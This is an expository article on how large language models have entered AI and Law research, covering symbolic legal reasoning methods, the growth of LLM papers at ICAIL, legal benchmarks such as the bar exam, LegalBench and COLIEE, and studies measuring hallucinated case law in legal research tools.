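# Large language models in AI and Law research and at the ICAIL conferences

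## The field of AI and Law before and after GPT

Artificial intelligence and law (AI and Law) is a research field that models legal reasoning by computer and builds AI tools for legal work. Its topics range from logics of obligation and permission to search engines that help lawyers find cases. The International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law (IAAIL), a nonprofit dating from 1987, runs the field's main conference, the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law (ICAIL). ICAIL first met in Boston in May 1987 and then every second year, according to the computer science bibliography dblp's *International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law (ICAIL)*. The annual JURIX conference began in 1988 and the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law* in 1992, according to *Artificial intelligence as law* (Verheij, 2020), the printed version of a speech Bart Verheij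 gave as IAAIL's president. The journal's founders included Carole Hafner, a computer scientist, and Donald Berman, a law professor.

For about thirty years, most AI and Law research used symbolic methods, also called knowledge-based AI, in which people write down rules, arguments or features of cases and a program reasons with them. Large language models (LLMs) such as OpenAI's GPT series work differently, and since 2023 they have accounted for a fast-growing share of the work at ICAIL. Three of the older methods illustrate what LLMs might replace.

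### Three symbolic methods

The most direct approach is to write the law down as rules that a computer can run. A small set of such rules is in use at the Dutch police, who receive about 60,000 reports of online trade fraud a year. Many of these describe no crime, because the seller has, for example, merely sent the wrong product. Bex (2024), in *AI, Law and beyond*, describes the system that he and his colleagues at the National Police Lab AI built to sort the reports. They modelled an article of the Dutch Criminal Code together with the police's own policy rules. Simplified, and set out as a logic program, the rules look roughly like this:

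```
fraud     :- paid, not_sent, deception.
deception :- false_location.
deception :- false_website.
not_sent  :- not_delivered, waited, not delivery_failure.
```

The sign ":-" reads "if" and a comma reads "and". In the last line, "not delivery_failure" means only that the program has found no proof of a delivery failure. (The police system itself stores the rules as structured arguments, in a formalism called ASPIC+, but the effect in this example is the same.)

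Suppose a woman reports that she paid, that the seller gave a false location and that nothing arrived. To prove fraud, the program works backwards through the conditions. Her report establishes the payment, and deception follows from the false location. But "not_sent" fails, because she has not said whether she waited for the parcel. The program can also work out that this is the missing fact to ask her about. It does not need to ask about the website, since deception is already proved, and it does not yet need to ask about a delivery failure, since there is no finding of "not sent" to cancel. If she did wait, fraud follows. If a delivery failure then comes to light, fraud is no longer proved. Logicians call such reasoning defeasible because new information can remove a conclusion, which never happens in a mathematical proof.

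Bex reports that the system agreed with police case workers about 90% of the time and cut the reporting process from around two hours per complaint to 15 minutes. He says rules suited the job because the domain is bounded and the rules are known.

Much of the law is harder to apply by matching facts to rules. Verheij gives the example of a 1967 Dutch Supreme Court decision about an inscription on a tower, "The Netherlands disarm". The court accepted that the sign could violate a provincial landscape regulation, but held that the regulation was not binding here because it conflicted with the constitutional freedom of speech. The judges had to treat the sign as speech and decide which of two apparently valid rules took precedence. A program that matches facts to rules does neither unless somebody has foreseen the problem. Verheij concludes that deciding a case is more like building and testing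 a theory in a critical discussion, and much of the field's work has therefore gone into modelling that discussion.

The standard tool for that is the argument attack graph, a diagram of arguments and the attacks between them. Verheij illustrates the reasoning with a stolen bicycle. A thief takes Mary's bike, and John later buys it for 20 euros. There are three arguments:

- A: Mary is the owner, because the bike was hers originally.
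- B: John is the owner, because he bought it.
- C: John could have known from the price that the bike was stolen, so the purchase gives him no claim.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. The program then applies two rules. An argument stands if it has no attackers or if all its attackers are defeated. An argument is defeated if an argument that stands attacks it. Nothing attacks C, so C stands and defeats B. That leaves A standing, so Mary owns the bike. If John had paid a normal price, there would be no C, so B would stand and defeat A.

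When arguments attack each other in a circle, the result can depend on how one reads the graph. If A and B attack each other and there is no C, a cautious reading accepts neither, while a bolder one allows two rival outcomes, one with Mary as owner and one with John. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung set out four such readings in 1995, in the article on which most later work builds. Verheij found eleven once he let arguments support as well as attack one another, and thought almost all of them irrelevant in practice. A more basic limit is that the graph determines only which arguments survive, so a person still has to supply the arguments and decide which ones attack which.

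Lawyers in common-law systems also reason from earlier decisions. The field's classic example of this is American trade-secret law, in which a plaintiff claims that a defendant misused confidential business information. Two well-known programs, HYPO and its descendant CATO, compare such disputes by their typical facts. CATO uses 26 factors, each a stereotypical pattern of facts that favours one side. For example, F6 (the plaintiff adopted security measures) favours the plaintiff, while F16 (others could learn the information by reverse-engineering the product) favours the defendant. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) lists all 26.

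Take an invented precedent that the plaintiff won, and a new dispute:

| | Precedent (plaintiff won) | New case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For the plaintiff | F6 security measures | F6 security measures; F4 defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement |
| For the defendant | F16 reverse-engineerable; F10 plaintiff told outsiders | F16 reverse-engineerable |

The earlier plaintiff won even though the product could be reverse-engineered and she had told outsiders about it. The new plaintiff has the same security measures and also a signed agreement, and he has told nobody. If the weaker set of facts was enough, the stronger set should be enough too. Lawyers call this an *a fortiori* argument. If W is the set of factors that favour the side that won the precedent, and L is the set that favours the other side, then the precedent supports the same result whenever W(precedent) ⊆ W(new case) and L(new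 case) ⊆ L(precedent). This means that the new case keeps everything that helped the winner and adds nothing that helps the loser.

If the defendant shows that he developed his product independently (factor F17), the second condition fails. The plaintiff can still cite the precedent as similar, but the defendant can distinguish it by pointing to F17, so the outcome is open. The method also does not capture differences in degree, because each factor is either present or absent. A locked cabinet and a guarded vault, for example, both count as F6.

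A lawyer can check the reasoning of all three methods line by line. But all three also need someone to write the rules, arguments or factors, and a person or program to read each new story and turn it into terms such as "paid" or "F16". That second step held the field back for a long time. For the free-text part of the police form, Bex and his colleagues tried several machine-learning approaches with acceptable results, but in the end relied mainly on regular expressions, which are fixed patterns of characters to search for.

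### How a large language model differs

An LLM is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict and generate text. Nobody writes the fraud rules or the 26 factors into it. Anything it has learned about trade secrets is stored in billions of numerical weights, which training adjusts to make the model better at predicting the next piece of text. A user describes the dispute in ordinary words, and the model generates an answer piece by piece, each piece depending on what came before. This solves the reading problem, since the user can enter the complaint just as the victim wrote it. But the reasons an LLM gives are generated text like the rest of its answer, with no separate derivation behind them like the one that led from "false_location" to "deception".

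Long before GPT, the field had found that a neural network can perform well without learning the right rule. In 1993 Trevor Bench-Capon trained networks on artificial cases about a welfare benefit that women could claim from 60 and men from 65. In Verheij's account, a network decided most cases correctly, but in the rule it had learned, age began to count well before 60 and the gap between the sexes was about 15 years instead of five. Training on cases that each failed only one condition brought the gap down to five years, though age still began to count too early. These networks were tiny compared with an LLM, so the experiment proves nothing about today's models.

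Researchers have begun to look for the rules inside LLMs directly. Zhang and Ashley fed short trade-secret stories, most of them written to express a particular factor, to three small open models and recorded the models' internal activations. They then trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations whether a given factor was present. It scored at least 0.998 for each of the 26 factors, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the stories did almost as well. The activations therefore contain information about the factors, but the test cannot show whether the models understand reverse-engineerability or have only learned how people write about it. It also does not show that a model uses the information when it answers a legal question.

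### The change at ICAIL

The published version of Floris Bex's 2023 address as IAAIL's president includes a short statistical history of ICAIL. In the 1990s the conference drew around 50 submissions and just under 100 participants. The first significant jump in both came in 2017, before GPT-class models existed. That year, papers on data-driven AI, meaning methods that learn from examples, outnumbered papers on knowledge-based AI for the first time. Bex attributes the jump to new hype around AI and Law, which he credits partly to the growth of data and to advances in language processing such as the transformer, the network design behind GPT. But the transformer can hardly explain the 2017 papers, since its inventors published it the week the conference met.

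Much of the excitement then was about predicting court decisions, and the gains were modest. Verheij cites a system that predicted US Supreme Court outcomes with 70% accuracy, compared with 60% for always guessing the historically more common outcome. Another reached 79% on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, compared with 50% for random guessing. To show that accuracy is a poor measure of legal reasoning, he imagines a machine with one button that always answers "guilty", which would have been right in 91 of 100 Dutch criminal cases according to national statistics.

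The Braga meeting was the first after the release of ChatGPT, and it had a record 134 submissions and more than 300 participants. Bex opened with GPT-4 passing the US bar exam and a lawyer being reprimanded for citing cases that GPT had invented, but he counted only "a few" papers on GPT and named three. Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme tested GPT-3 on statutory reasoning, or applying the text of a statute to a set of facts. Cong Jiang and Xiaolei Yang prompted LLMs to predict judgments using legal syllogisms, and Jaromír Savelka used GPT to label passages of legal text. Only the first of these was a full paper; dblp's *19th ICAIL 2023* lists the other two as short papers. Bex also saw a stable core of knowledge-based work and more papers that combined the two approaches, and he urged the field to pursue this combination.

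The share of ICAIL papers that name LLMs or generative AI in the title rose from 5% in 2023 (three of 58) to 29% in 2025 (21 of 73), when the conference was held in Chicago. The three papers from 2023 are the ones Bex named. The conference totals come from rankdblp, a site that reproduces dblp's lists.

Titles are a rough measure. One of the 21 papers is about copyright disputes over generative AI and may not use an LLM. The count also leaves out a paper on a "generative-symbolic" chatbot, two on retrieval-augmented generation (in which a model answers from documents found by a search) and two on optimising prompts. Including those five raises the share to 36%. Either way, about a third of the papers were on a technology that had been marginal at the previous conference.

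Some of the 21 titles describe tests of the models, such as *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*. Others describe tools for particular tasks, including statutory research and tax foreclosure. A handful connect LLMs to older methods, for instance by having a model translate traffic rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. Purely symbolic work continued alongside these papers, including research on the logic of judicial permission and on the consistency of sets of precedents.

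There was also a surge of LLM papers at *Artificial Intelligence and Law Journal*. Its special issue on LLMs in the legal domain received 55 submissions, a record for its special issues, and the editors accepted 15 (Ghosh, 2025).

IAAIL also made ICAIL annual from the 2025 edition onwards, announcing the change in *ICAIL 2026* (2025), the call for papers for the 2026 meeting. The list of topics includes "neuro-symbolic approaches", which combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, and applications of generative AI. IAAIL asks that papers on generative AI, machine learning or data mining do more than report metrics, and it strongly encourages attempts to reproduce earlier results.

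The 2026 conference met in Singapore from 8 to 12 June, the first ICAIL in Asia. More than 250 people attended, according to the hosts' report, *21st International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law (ICAIL 2026)* (SMU Centre for Digital Law). Attendance was lower than in Braga, but Braga allowed online participation, which Singapore permitted only by exception, and the previous meeting had been just a year before. A full-day workshop, LAW’26, dealt with legal agents, AI systems that carry out legal tasks in several steps. Ken Satoh, a Japanese researcher who has long worked on legal reasoning in Prolog, gave one of the three keynotes. He presented an approach in which an LLM extracts the rules and facts from text and Prolog does the reasoning.

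## Exams and benchmarks: what the scores show

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Most American states require new lawyers to pass a bar exam, and many use the same one, the Uniform Bar Exam. It takes 12 hours and is scored out of 400 points: 200 for multiple-choice questions, 120 for six essays and 80 for two practical tasks, such as writing a memo. In most of the states that use it, 270 points is enough to pass.

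Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, tested an early version of GPT-4 on all three parts of the bar exam. They used an official full-length practice test for the multiple-choice part and the questions from July 2022 for the rest. GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 49.2% for ChatGPT and 68% for the average student on the exam board's practice platform. It did best in contracts (88.1%) and worst in civil procedure (61.1%), and it fell below the average student in constitutional law and torts. Its written answers averaged 4.2 out of 6. Its total score was about 297 points, a clear pass.

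When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model's bar exam score was around the top 10% of test takers. Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, examined that claim in the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law*. OpenAI had cited no source, and the exam board publishes no percentiles. The claim probably came from a footnote in an early draft of the Katz study, which used an online chart to place GPT-4 near the 90th percentile. The figure fits a chart for the February 2019 Illinois exam. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and repeat takers score much lower than first-time takers.

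Martínez kept GPT-4's reported score and changed the people he compared it with. The table gives the approximate percentage of each group that GPT-4 outscored:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February takers | 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July takers | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time takers | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time takers who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

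(For the whole exam, Martínez also gives 48 instead of 45 in the last row.)

The July group still includes repeaters, who make up about 23% of the total. Nobody publishes the full distribution of first-timers' scores, so Martínez assumed a bell curve around their known average. That average is 143.8 points on the multiple-choice half, and the exam board scales the written half to roughly the same average. GPT-4 scored about 158 on the multiple-choice half, well above the average first-timer, and 140 on the written half, slightly below average.

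The last row leaves out everyone who failed. Suppose 100 people sit the exam for the first time. GPT-4 outscores 62 of them, but Martínez's figures imply that about 30 of those 62 failed. That leaves 70 people who passed, of whom GPT-4 outscores 32, or roughly 45%. The drop from the 90th to the 68th percentile is enough to refute the top-10% claim and, unlike the lower two rows, does not depend on his assumptions about the curve.

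Tech Brew (2024) reported that Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but objected that trained bar graders had not marked the essays. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers rejected his conclusion about the percentile. Only a large error in the essay marks would turn the pass into a fail, though, since GPT-4 could have lost 28 points on the written half and still reached 270.

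### LegalBench and the invented statutes

A single exam total does not show which legal skills a model has. LegalBench, which Neel Guha and colleagues released in 2023, is a benchmark (a set of questions with agreed answers, used to compare systems) that tests these skills separately. About 40 contributors, many of them lawyers or legal scholars, supplied its 162 tasks. The tasks cover six types of legal reasoning: spotting the legal issue, recalling a rule, applying a rule, stating the outcome under a rule, interpreting a text and understanding how a legal argument works.

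One task gives the model a short description of some evidence and asks whether it is hearsay, which is a statement made out of court that a party uses to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay. A bystander's remark that the light was red is hearsay if a witness repeats it in court to prove that the light was red, but not if the point is only to prove that the bystander could speak. Guha and colleagues ran 20 models on the benchmark, and GPT-4 did best overall. It was better at stating the outcome under a rule than at recalling the rule itself.

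The tasks are public, so the training data of later models may include the test questions or answers. This is called contamination, and it inflates scores. Tests that use real statutes have a similar problem, because a model may answer from what it learned about the law in training instead of from the text it is given.

*Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, ICAIL 2023) tested GPT-3 on an existing set of questions about US tax law. GPT-3 beat the best earlier published results, but it made clear errors, and its knowledge of the actual tax statutes was imperfect. The researchers then wrote simple statutes full of made-up terms, which GPT-3 could not have seen before. A statute in this style might provide that "a florp is any dax" and "a dax is any wug or blick", and the question might be whether a wug is a florp. Legal knowledge doesn't help with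 such a question, which a careful reader can answer from the text alone. GPT-3 did poorly even on straightforward questions of this kind.

That result is for a model from 2022. The field has its own yearly competition, which measures how well newer models apply a statute.

### COLIEE: new bar questions every year

The Competition on Legal Information Extraction and Entailment (COLIEE) has run since 2014. In its Task 4, a system reads one or more articles of the Japanese Civil Code and a statement from the Japanese bar exam, and decides whether the statement follows from the articles. For example, Article 5 of the Code requires a minor to have a legal representative's consent for a legal act, except for acts by which the minor merely gains a right or is released from a duty. The statement that a minor can accept an unconditional gift without consent follows from this article, but only because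 of the exception.

COLIEE guards against contamination by taking its test questions from a recent exam and allowing only open models, which anyone can download, released before a cut-off date. The 109 questions used in 2024 came from the 2023 bar exam, according to the Center for Juris-Informatics. Models in the 2025 competition had to date from before July 2024 (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *NOWJ@COLIEE 2025*), and the cut-off for 2026 was 15 July 2025. The open-model rule excludes the strongest commercial systems. On a broader set of Japanese bar questions, Cao, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *JBE-QA*, found that closed models did best when they reasoned before answering.

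Scores on Task 4 are now very high. The 2025 winner got 66 questions right (90.4%), and the next team got 60. In 2026 the winner got 79 of 82 (96.3%), and two other teams got 78. The questions change each year, so an easier exam could explain some of the gain, but individual teams also improved a great deal. NOWJ, a team from Hanoi, went from 74% to 88%.

*Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles* (Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2026) describes the winning system, which is built around votes among models from three families (DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen) with different instructions. On 258 older bar questions, the best single model scored 84.9% and a plain vote of nine scored 91.9%. Voting helps because models from different families make different mistakes. The team chose the nine by searching for the best combination on those same 258 questions, which inflates that score, but the plain vote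 also scored 93.9% on the new exam.

Two of the winner's three remaining errors came from exceptions beginning with "provided that", which most of the models misread as cancelling the main rule. In the third, all nine models missed the difference between "all" and "any".

COLIEE's other tasks are further from being solved. Two of them ask a system to find material in Canadian case law, and the organisers score them by F1. If P is the share of the returned items that are right, and R is the share of the right items that the system returned, then F1 = 2PR/(P + R), with a maximum of 1. Ngo, Le and colleagues (2026), in *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026*, give most of the latest results:

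| Task | Best in 2025 | Best in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the earlier cases that a judgment cited (F1) | 0.335 | 0.422 |
| Find the paragraphs that support a decision (F1) | 0.320 | 0.490 |
| Bar questions with the articles supplied (accuracy) | 90.4% | 96.3% |
| Predict the outcome of a Japanese tort case (accuracy) | 76.5% | 73.1% |

The 73.1% score is from an unofficial entry by Alshehri and colleagues; the best official entry scored 72.7%. Defendants won 60.5% of the tort cases in the training data, so a program that always picked the defendant would not score much lower.

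A low score can also be partly due to how a team interprets the task. In the paragraph task, Alshehri and colleagues told their models to pick at most one paragraph because most of the practice cases had only one right answer, but the test cases had almost three on average. After the competition, they changed only that instruction, and their F1 rose from 0.343 to 0.555, above the winner's.

In 2026 the organisers also made Task 3 harder by requiring systems to find the relevant articles themselves and submit them with their answers (Satoh, 2026, *COLIEE2026 Call for Participation*). Ngo and colleagues won with 78 of 82 answers correct. They found every relevant article, but their selection score implies that only about one in twenty of the articles they returned was relevant. The runner-up answered 74 questions correctly and selected articles far more precisely. Teams were ranked by the accuracy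 of their answers, but a lawyer who wanted to check those answers would probably prefer the runner-up's system.

### Right answers and sound reasons

Several newer benchmarks also test how well a model supports its answer. LEXam contains 2,841 open questions and 2,045 multiple-choice questions, in English and German, from 340 law exams in 116 university courses. The open questions come with guidance on the reasoning an examiner would expect, such as which issue to spot and which rule to apply. In 2025 the models struggled most with open questions that required several connected steps, according to a talk abstract on the Max Planck Institute's *LEXam* (2025) page.

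*CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models confuse one legal system with another. It contains 385 sets of facts that mention no country, each with an answer under the law of China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's ratification, in California the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a parent's consent before or after the purchase.

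The benchmark turns such facts into three kinds of question. The model gives the answer for one legal system, picks the option with all three answers right, or matches each system to an answer from a list. It must also cite the law, and the citation score is an F1 in percent.

| Model | One system | Pick the combination | Match each system | Citations, one system | Citations, matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
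| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 | 60.0 | 18.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 | 46.1 | 24.4 |

The near-perfect scores are partly a result of how Yang and colleagues selected the questions. They kept a question only if three LLMs independently gave the same answer with matching citations, and legally trained reviewers then checked it. The test therefore excludes questions on which these strong models disagreed.

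The low matching scores are harder to explain, because those questions went through the same filter, and two of the three filtering models were close predecessors of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yang and colleagues think the models have learned the rules but match them to the wrong legal system. That fits some of the smaller models, which often got one or two of the three matches right. But GPT-5.6 seems to have got all three wrong in most of the questions it failed, which could just as well come from trouble with the answer format. The citation scores are more convincing. Even when the models' answers were almost always right, their citations often did not match the law that supports the answer.

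In a smaller study, people graded the reasoning itself. For *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) collected 30 recent judgments of the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of expression. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts and the relevant national law, and asked it to assess the case and predict whether the court had found a violation. In such cases the court asks whether the state interfered with the freedom, and whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim and was necessary in a democratic society. One prompt gave only basic instructions, another set out these four steps as an expert had described them, and a third had the model work out the steps from the court's official guide.

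Three senior law students graded answers for 22 of the cases. The court had found a violation in 17 of the 22, so a program that always answered "violation" would have been right 77% of the time. GPT-5.4 was hardly better at predicting the outcome. It got 17 right with either of the detailed prompts and 18 with the basic prompt.

The grades for reasoning did differ. On a scale of 1 to 5 for how thoroughly the answer covered each step, the basic prompt averaged 3.95 and the expert's prompt 4.45. GPT-5.4 nearly always went through the four steps, and it never cited a paragraph of the facts that did not exist. Its weaknesses were in the legal judgment. In a Turkish case about printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner, the court accepted the restriction because checking large amounts of paper for hidden messages would overburden the prison staff. The model missed this practical point. In the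 same case one of its answers said that the facts "strongly" supported a finding of unlawfulness, and then went on to the next step as if the matter were still open. (The comparison was not entirely fair, because the court had also read the parties' arguments, which the model had not.)

Answers with better reasoning were no more likely to predict the outcome correctly (correlation 0.08). Each prompt produced only four or five wrong predictions, too few to rule out a real connection. The results still show that a prediction score cannot replace a grade on the reasoning, since a model can score 77% by always predicting the most common outcome, whatever reasoning it gives.

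### Contamination and grading

Contamination is difficult to rule out without access to a model's training data. For the bar exam, Katz and colleagues had OpenAI check the test questions against GPT-4's training data. OpenAI found no overlap, but other researchers cannot repeat that check. The usual alternative is to test models on recent material, which has to be very recent. Raina and colleagues chose judgments published from April 2025 onwards because models in their early experiments had memorised famous cases. GPT-5.4's knowledge runs to the end of August 2025, so it could still have seen about half of the new judgments. Researchers can also have a program generate new puzzles, for instance about witnesses.

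A benchmark score depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a prompt that works on one year's questions can fail on another's. A sharp drop on new questions therefore does not always mean that the model had seen the old ones in training. One of the methods that Ngo and colleagues entered in COLIEE told DeepSeek-V3 to reason through a strict series of logical steps. The model scored 90% on the bar questions from the 2020 competition and exactly 50% on those from 2026, about what it would have got by answering "no" every time. When the same model received 12 solved examples instead of the strict steps, it scored 89% on the old questions and 88% on the new ones. If it had simply memorised the old answers, its score should have dropped sharply with this prompt too. Ngo and colleagues suspect that the strict instructions made it reject too many statements.

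Open-ended written answers make it harder to score well by guessing or elimination, but their scores depend on the graders' judgment. In the human rights study, two students' grades for thoroughness were usually within one point of each other. Corrected for chance, however, their agreement was only 0.09, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Raina and colleagues attribute this to almost all the grades being 4s and 5s, which meant that even careless graders would often have agreed. That is a fair defence of the students, but it also means that their grades are poor at distinguishing a good answer from a slightly better one. The ranking of the prompts is more reliable, since all three students put the expert's prompt first and the basic one last.

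Human grading is also slow, so LEXam uses an LLM as the grader and has experts check its work. Raina and colleagues tried three LLM graders on the human rights answers. The LLMs agreed with one another more than the students did (0.41), but their grades correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Some of that weakness must come from noise in the students' own grades. Still, agreement among LLM graders doesn't prove that they are right, because they may make the same mistakes. For now, studies of legal writing need human experts, as in the work on Japanese bar essays that Jungmin Choi of Tokyo Metropolitan University presented at ICAIL 2026.

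## Invented law and unstable answers: measurements and court cases

A model that passes a bar exam can still cite a case that does not exist. A legal hallucination is a statement about the law that a model presents as fact and that is false. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, give 20 examples from commercial research tools, and three of them show quite different faults:

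- Inventing an authority. A Westlaw tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules about the effect of certain deadlines. There is no such paragraph.
- Misstating a real authority. The same tool answered that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan money, and cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*. The case is real, but the court held the opposite.
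- Contradicting a text that the model has in front of it. Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on a library of articles for lawyers, answered that the law can bar people under domestic-violence restraining orders from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes Texas. According to the article it cited, the Fifth Circuit had held the federal ban unconstitutional.

A lawyer can catch an invented authority by looking it up, but has to read a real one to find out that the model has misstated it. Anyone can spot a contradiction by comparing the answer with the supplied text, but an answer that contradicts the text may still be true. In June 2024, shortly after the test, the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit on the gun ban, so the tool's answer would now be right even though it contradicts the article.

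Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, therefore label separately whether the supplied passages support an answer and whether the answer is correct. In half of their test material, they also left out the relevant passage, so the right response was to decline to answer.

### What older models remembered about cases

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, made the first large measurement. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 more than 800,000 questions about real US federal cases, which the models had to answer from memory. The questions covered 14 tasks, ranging from confirming that a case exists to stating its central holding. For most tasks, they drew 5,000 cases from each level of the federal courts.

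For nine of the tasks, Dahl and colleagues could compare the answers with existing records, such as databases of who wrote each opinion. For the other five, including the central holding, they had no such record, so they asked the same question twice with some randomness switched on and had GPT-4 check whether the answers contradicted each other. If they did, at least one had to be false. This method misses cases where a model gives the same false answer twice, so it produces only a minimum rate of false answers.

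On the nine tasks with records, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%, with the other two in between. These averages hide large differences between tasks and courts. The table gives GPT-4's rates in percent:

| Question about a case | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which court decided it? | 0 | 49 | 83 |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80 | 96 | 92 |
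| What is its citation? | 69 | 47 | 27 |
| Which earlier case does it cite? | 83 | 96 | 93 |
| What is its central holding? (minimum) | 60 | 83 | 77 |

The zero is less impressive than it looks, because the question included the citation, and only Supreme Court cases appear in the series *U.S. Reports*. Overall, the models did worst on cases from the district courts, where most federal cases begin, although GPT-4's citations show the reverse pattern. Among Supreme Court cases, the models did worse on obscure cases than on famous ones, and worse on the oldest and newest than on those from the decades after the Second World War. When asked whether an appeals court had affirmed or reversed the decision below, GPT-4 was wrong half the time, which is no better than guessing.

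The rates also depend on how often a model refuses to answer, because Dahl and colleagues counted refusals as non-hallucinations. When they asked GPT-4 for a quotation from an appeals court opinion, its hallucination rate was 0.1% with a plain prompt and 64% with a prompt that included examples, probably because it refused in the first case and tried to answer in the second.

The models also made errors when a question contained a false assumption. When asked for the year in which the Supreme Court overruled a case that was never overruled, GPT-4 accepted the premise 53% of the time and PaLM 2 accepted it every time. Llama 2 almost never accepted it, but it also rejected many true statements.

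### Research tools that look things up

All four of those models are long out of date, and a lawyer would not normally work from memory. Commercial research tools use retrieval-augmented generation, with a legal database as the source. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

Magesh and colleagues tested these claims in spring 2024 with 202 questions, which they had registered publicly in advance. They entered the questions by hand and graded the answers themselves. A fourth person graded 48 of the answers without seeing the first grades and agreed with them 85% of the time.

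They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or cited a source that did not support it. Suppose a tool correctly answers that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. If it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, the answer is a hallucination. If it cites nothing, the answer is merely incomplete, as is a refusal. The results, in percent, were roughly:

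| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 |

GPT-4, without a legal database, hallucinated more often than any of the three tools. Ask Practical Law AI matches Lexis+ AI in the last column mainly because it often failed to give a full answer. When incomplete answers are excluded, its hallucination rate is about 45%, compared with 21% for Lexis+ AI and 44% for Westlaw. Westlaw's answers were the longest, which gave them more chances to contain an error. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations and poor retrieval to 20%, so a better search engine would not have prevented most of them.

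The first version of the study covered only Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. Thomson Reuters objected that it had not built the product for researching cases and statutes, and that tests should use realistic questions. LawNext (2024), a legal technology site, pointed out that the "nearly zero" remark had been about the Westlaw tool, which the researchers had not tested. Magesh and colleagues answered that the company had refused them access to that tool three times. They added the Westlaw tool to the study once they had access, and it hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

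Thomson Reuters then said that its own tests, based on how customers use the Westlaw tool, showed about 90% accuracy (Artificial Lawyer, *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study*, 2024). That figure and the 42% could both be right if customers ask easier questions and the company counts incomplete answers differently, but outsiders cannot check an internal test. Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions do not represent everyday use. They chose hard ones to test the vendors' claim that retrieval had solved the problem, and a rate of one in three is enough to show that it had not. Trick questions do not explain the result, because only 22 of the 202 questions contained a false premise and accuracy was highest on those.

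LexisNexis said it had never promised perfection, only that its linked citations were real. That promise doesn't rule out false answers. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed, it answered falsely, with a working link to a real case by a different judge.

These percentages are for products from early 2024, and LexisNexis had released a second version of its tool by the time the study appeared.

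### Japanese bar essays

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) measured hallucinations in long written answers. The researchers gave 21 essay questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams to GPT-4o, o3 (a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers) and Claude 3 Opus. Each model answered every question once with only the question, once with sample answers to earlier questions, and once with both the sample answers and the text of the relevant statutes. Seven law faculty members, one for each subject, graded the resulting 189 essays.

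The average grade was 25.6 out of 100. In the real exam, a grade below 25 is an automatic fail. The experts rated 162 essays "poor", 17 "adequate", 10 "good" and none "excellent".

A law graduate then checked every law and precedent the essays mentioned. A mention counted as a hallucination if the name or number did not match a real law or precedent, or if a quotation contradicted the original. Of 441 mentions of precedents, 295 (66.9%) were hallucinations, compared with 381 of 2,575 mentions of laws (14.8%). Four out of five of these hallucinations came from o3, so both percentages mostly reflect that model's errors.

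Supplying the statutes helped some models much more than others:

| Model | Grade with sample answers | Grade with statutes added | False mentions with sample answers | False mentions with statutes added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 16.8 | 17.6 | 11.5% | 10.2% |
| o3 | 29.4 | 30.5 | 30.8% | 22.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 30.4 | 37.1 | 17.6% | 5.1% |

GPT-4o's essays got the worst grades even though its hallucination rate was lower than o3's. The rate was lower partly because GPT-4o cited only about six laws or precedents per essay, compared with 29 for o3. Giving the models the text of the statutes did little to improve their reasoning. The experts mentioned missing or wrong statutes less often, but they complained about weak application of the law to the facts almost as often as before. The test was also easier than legal practice, because one of the researchers had picked out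 the relevant articles by hand. A lawyer's search would return irrelevant articles too, and the selection gave the models hints about the legal issues.

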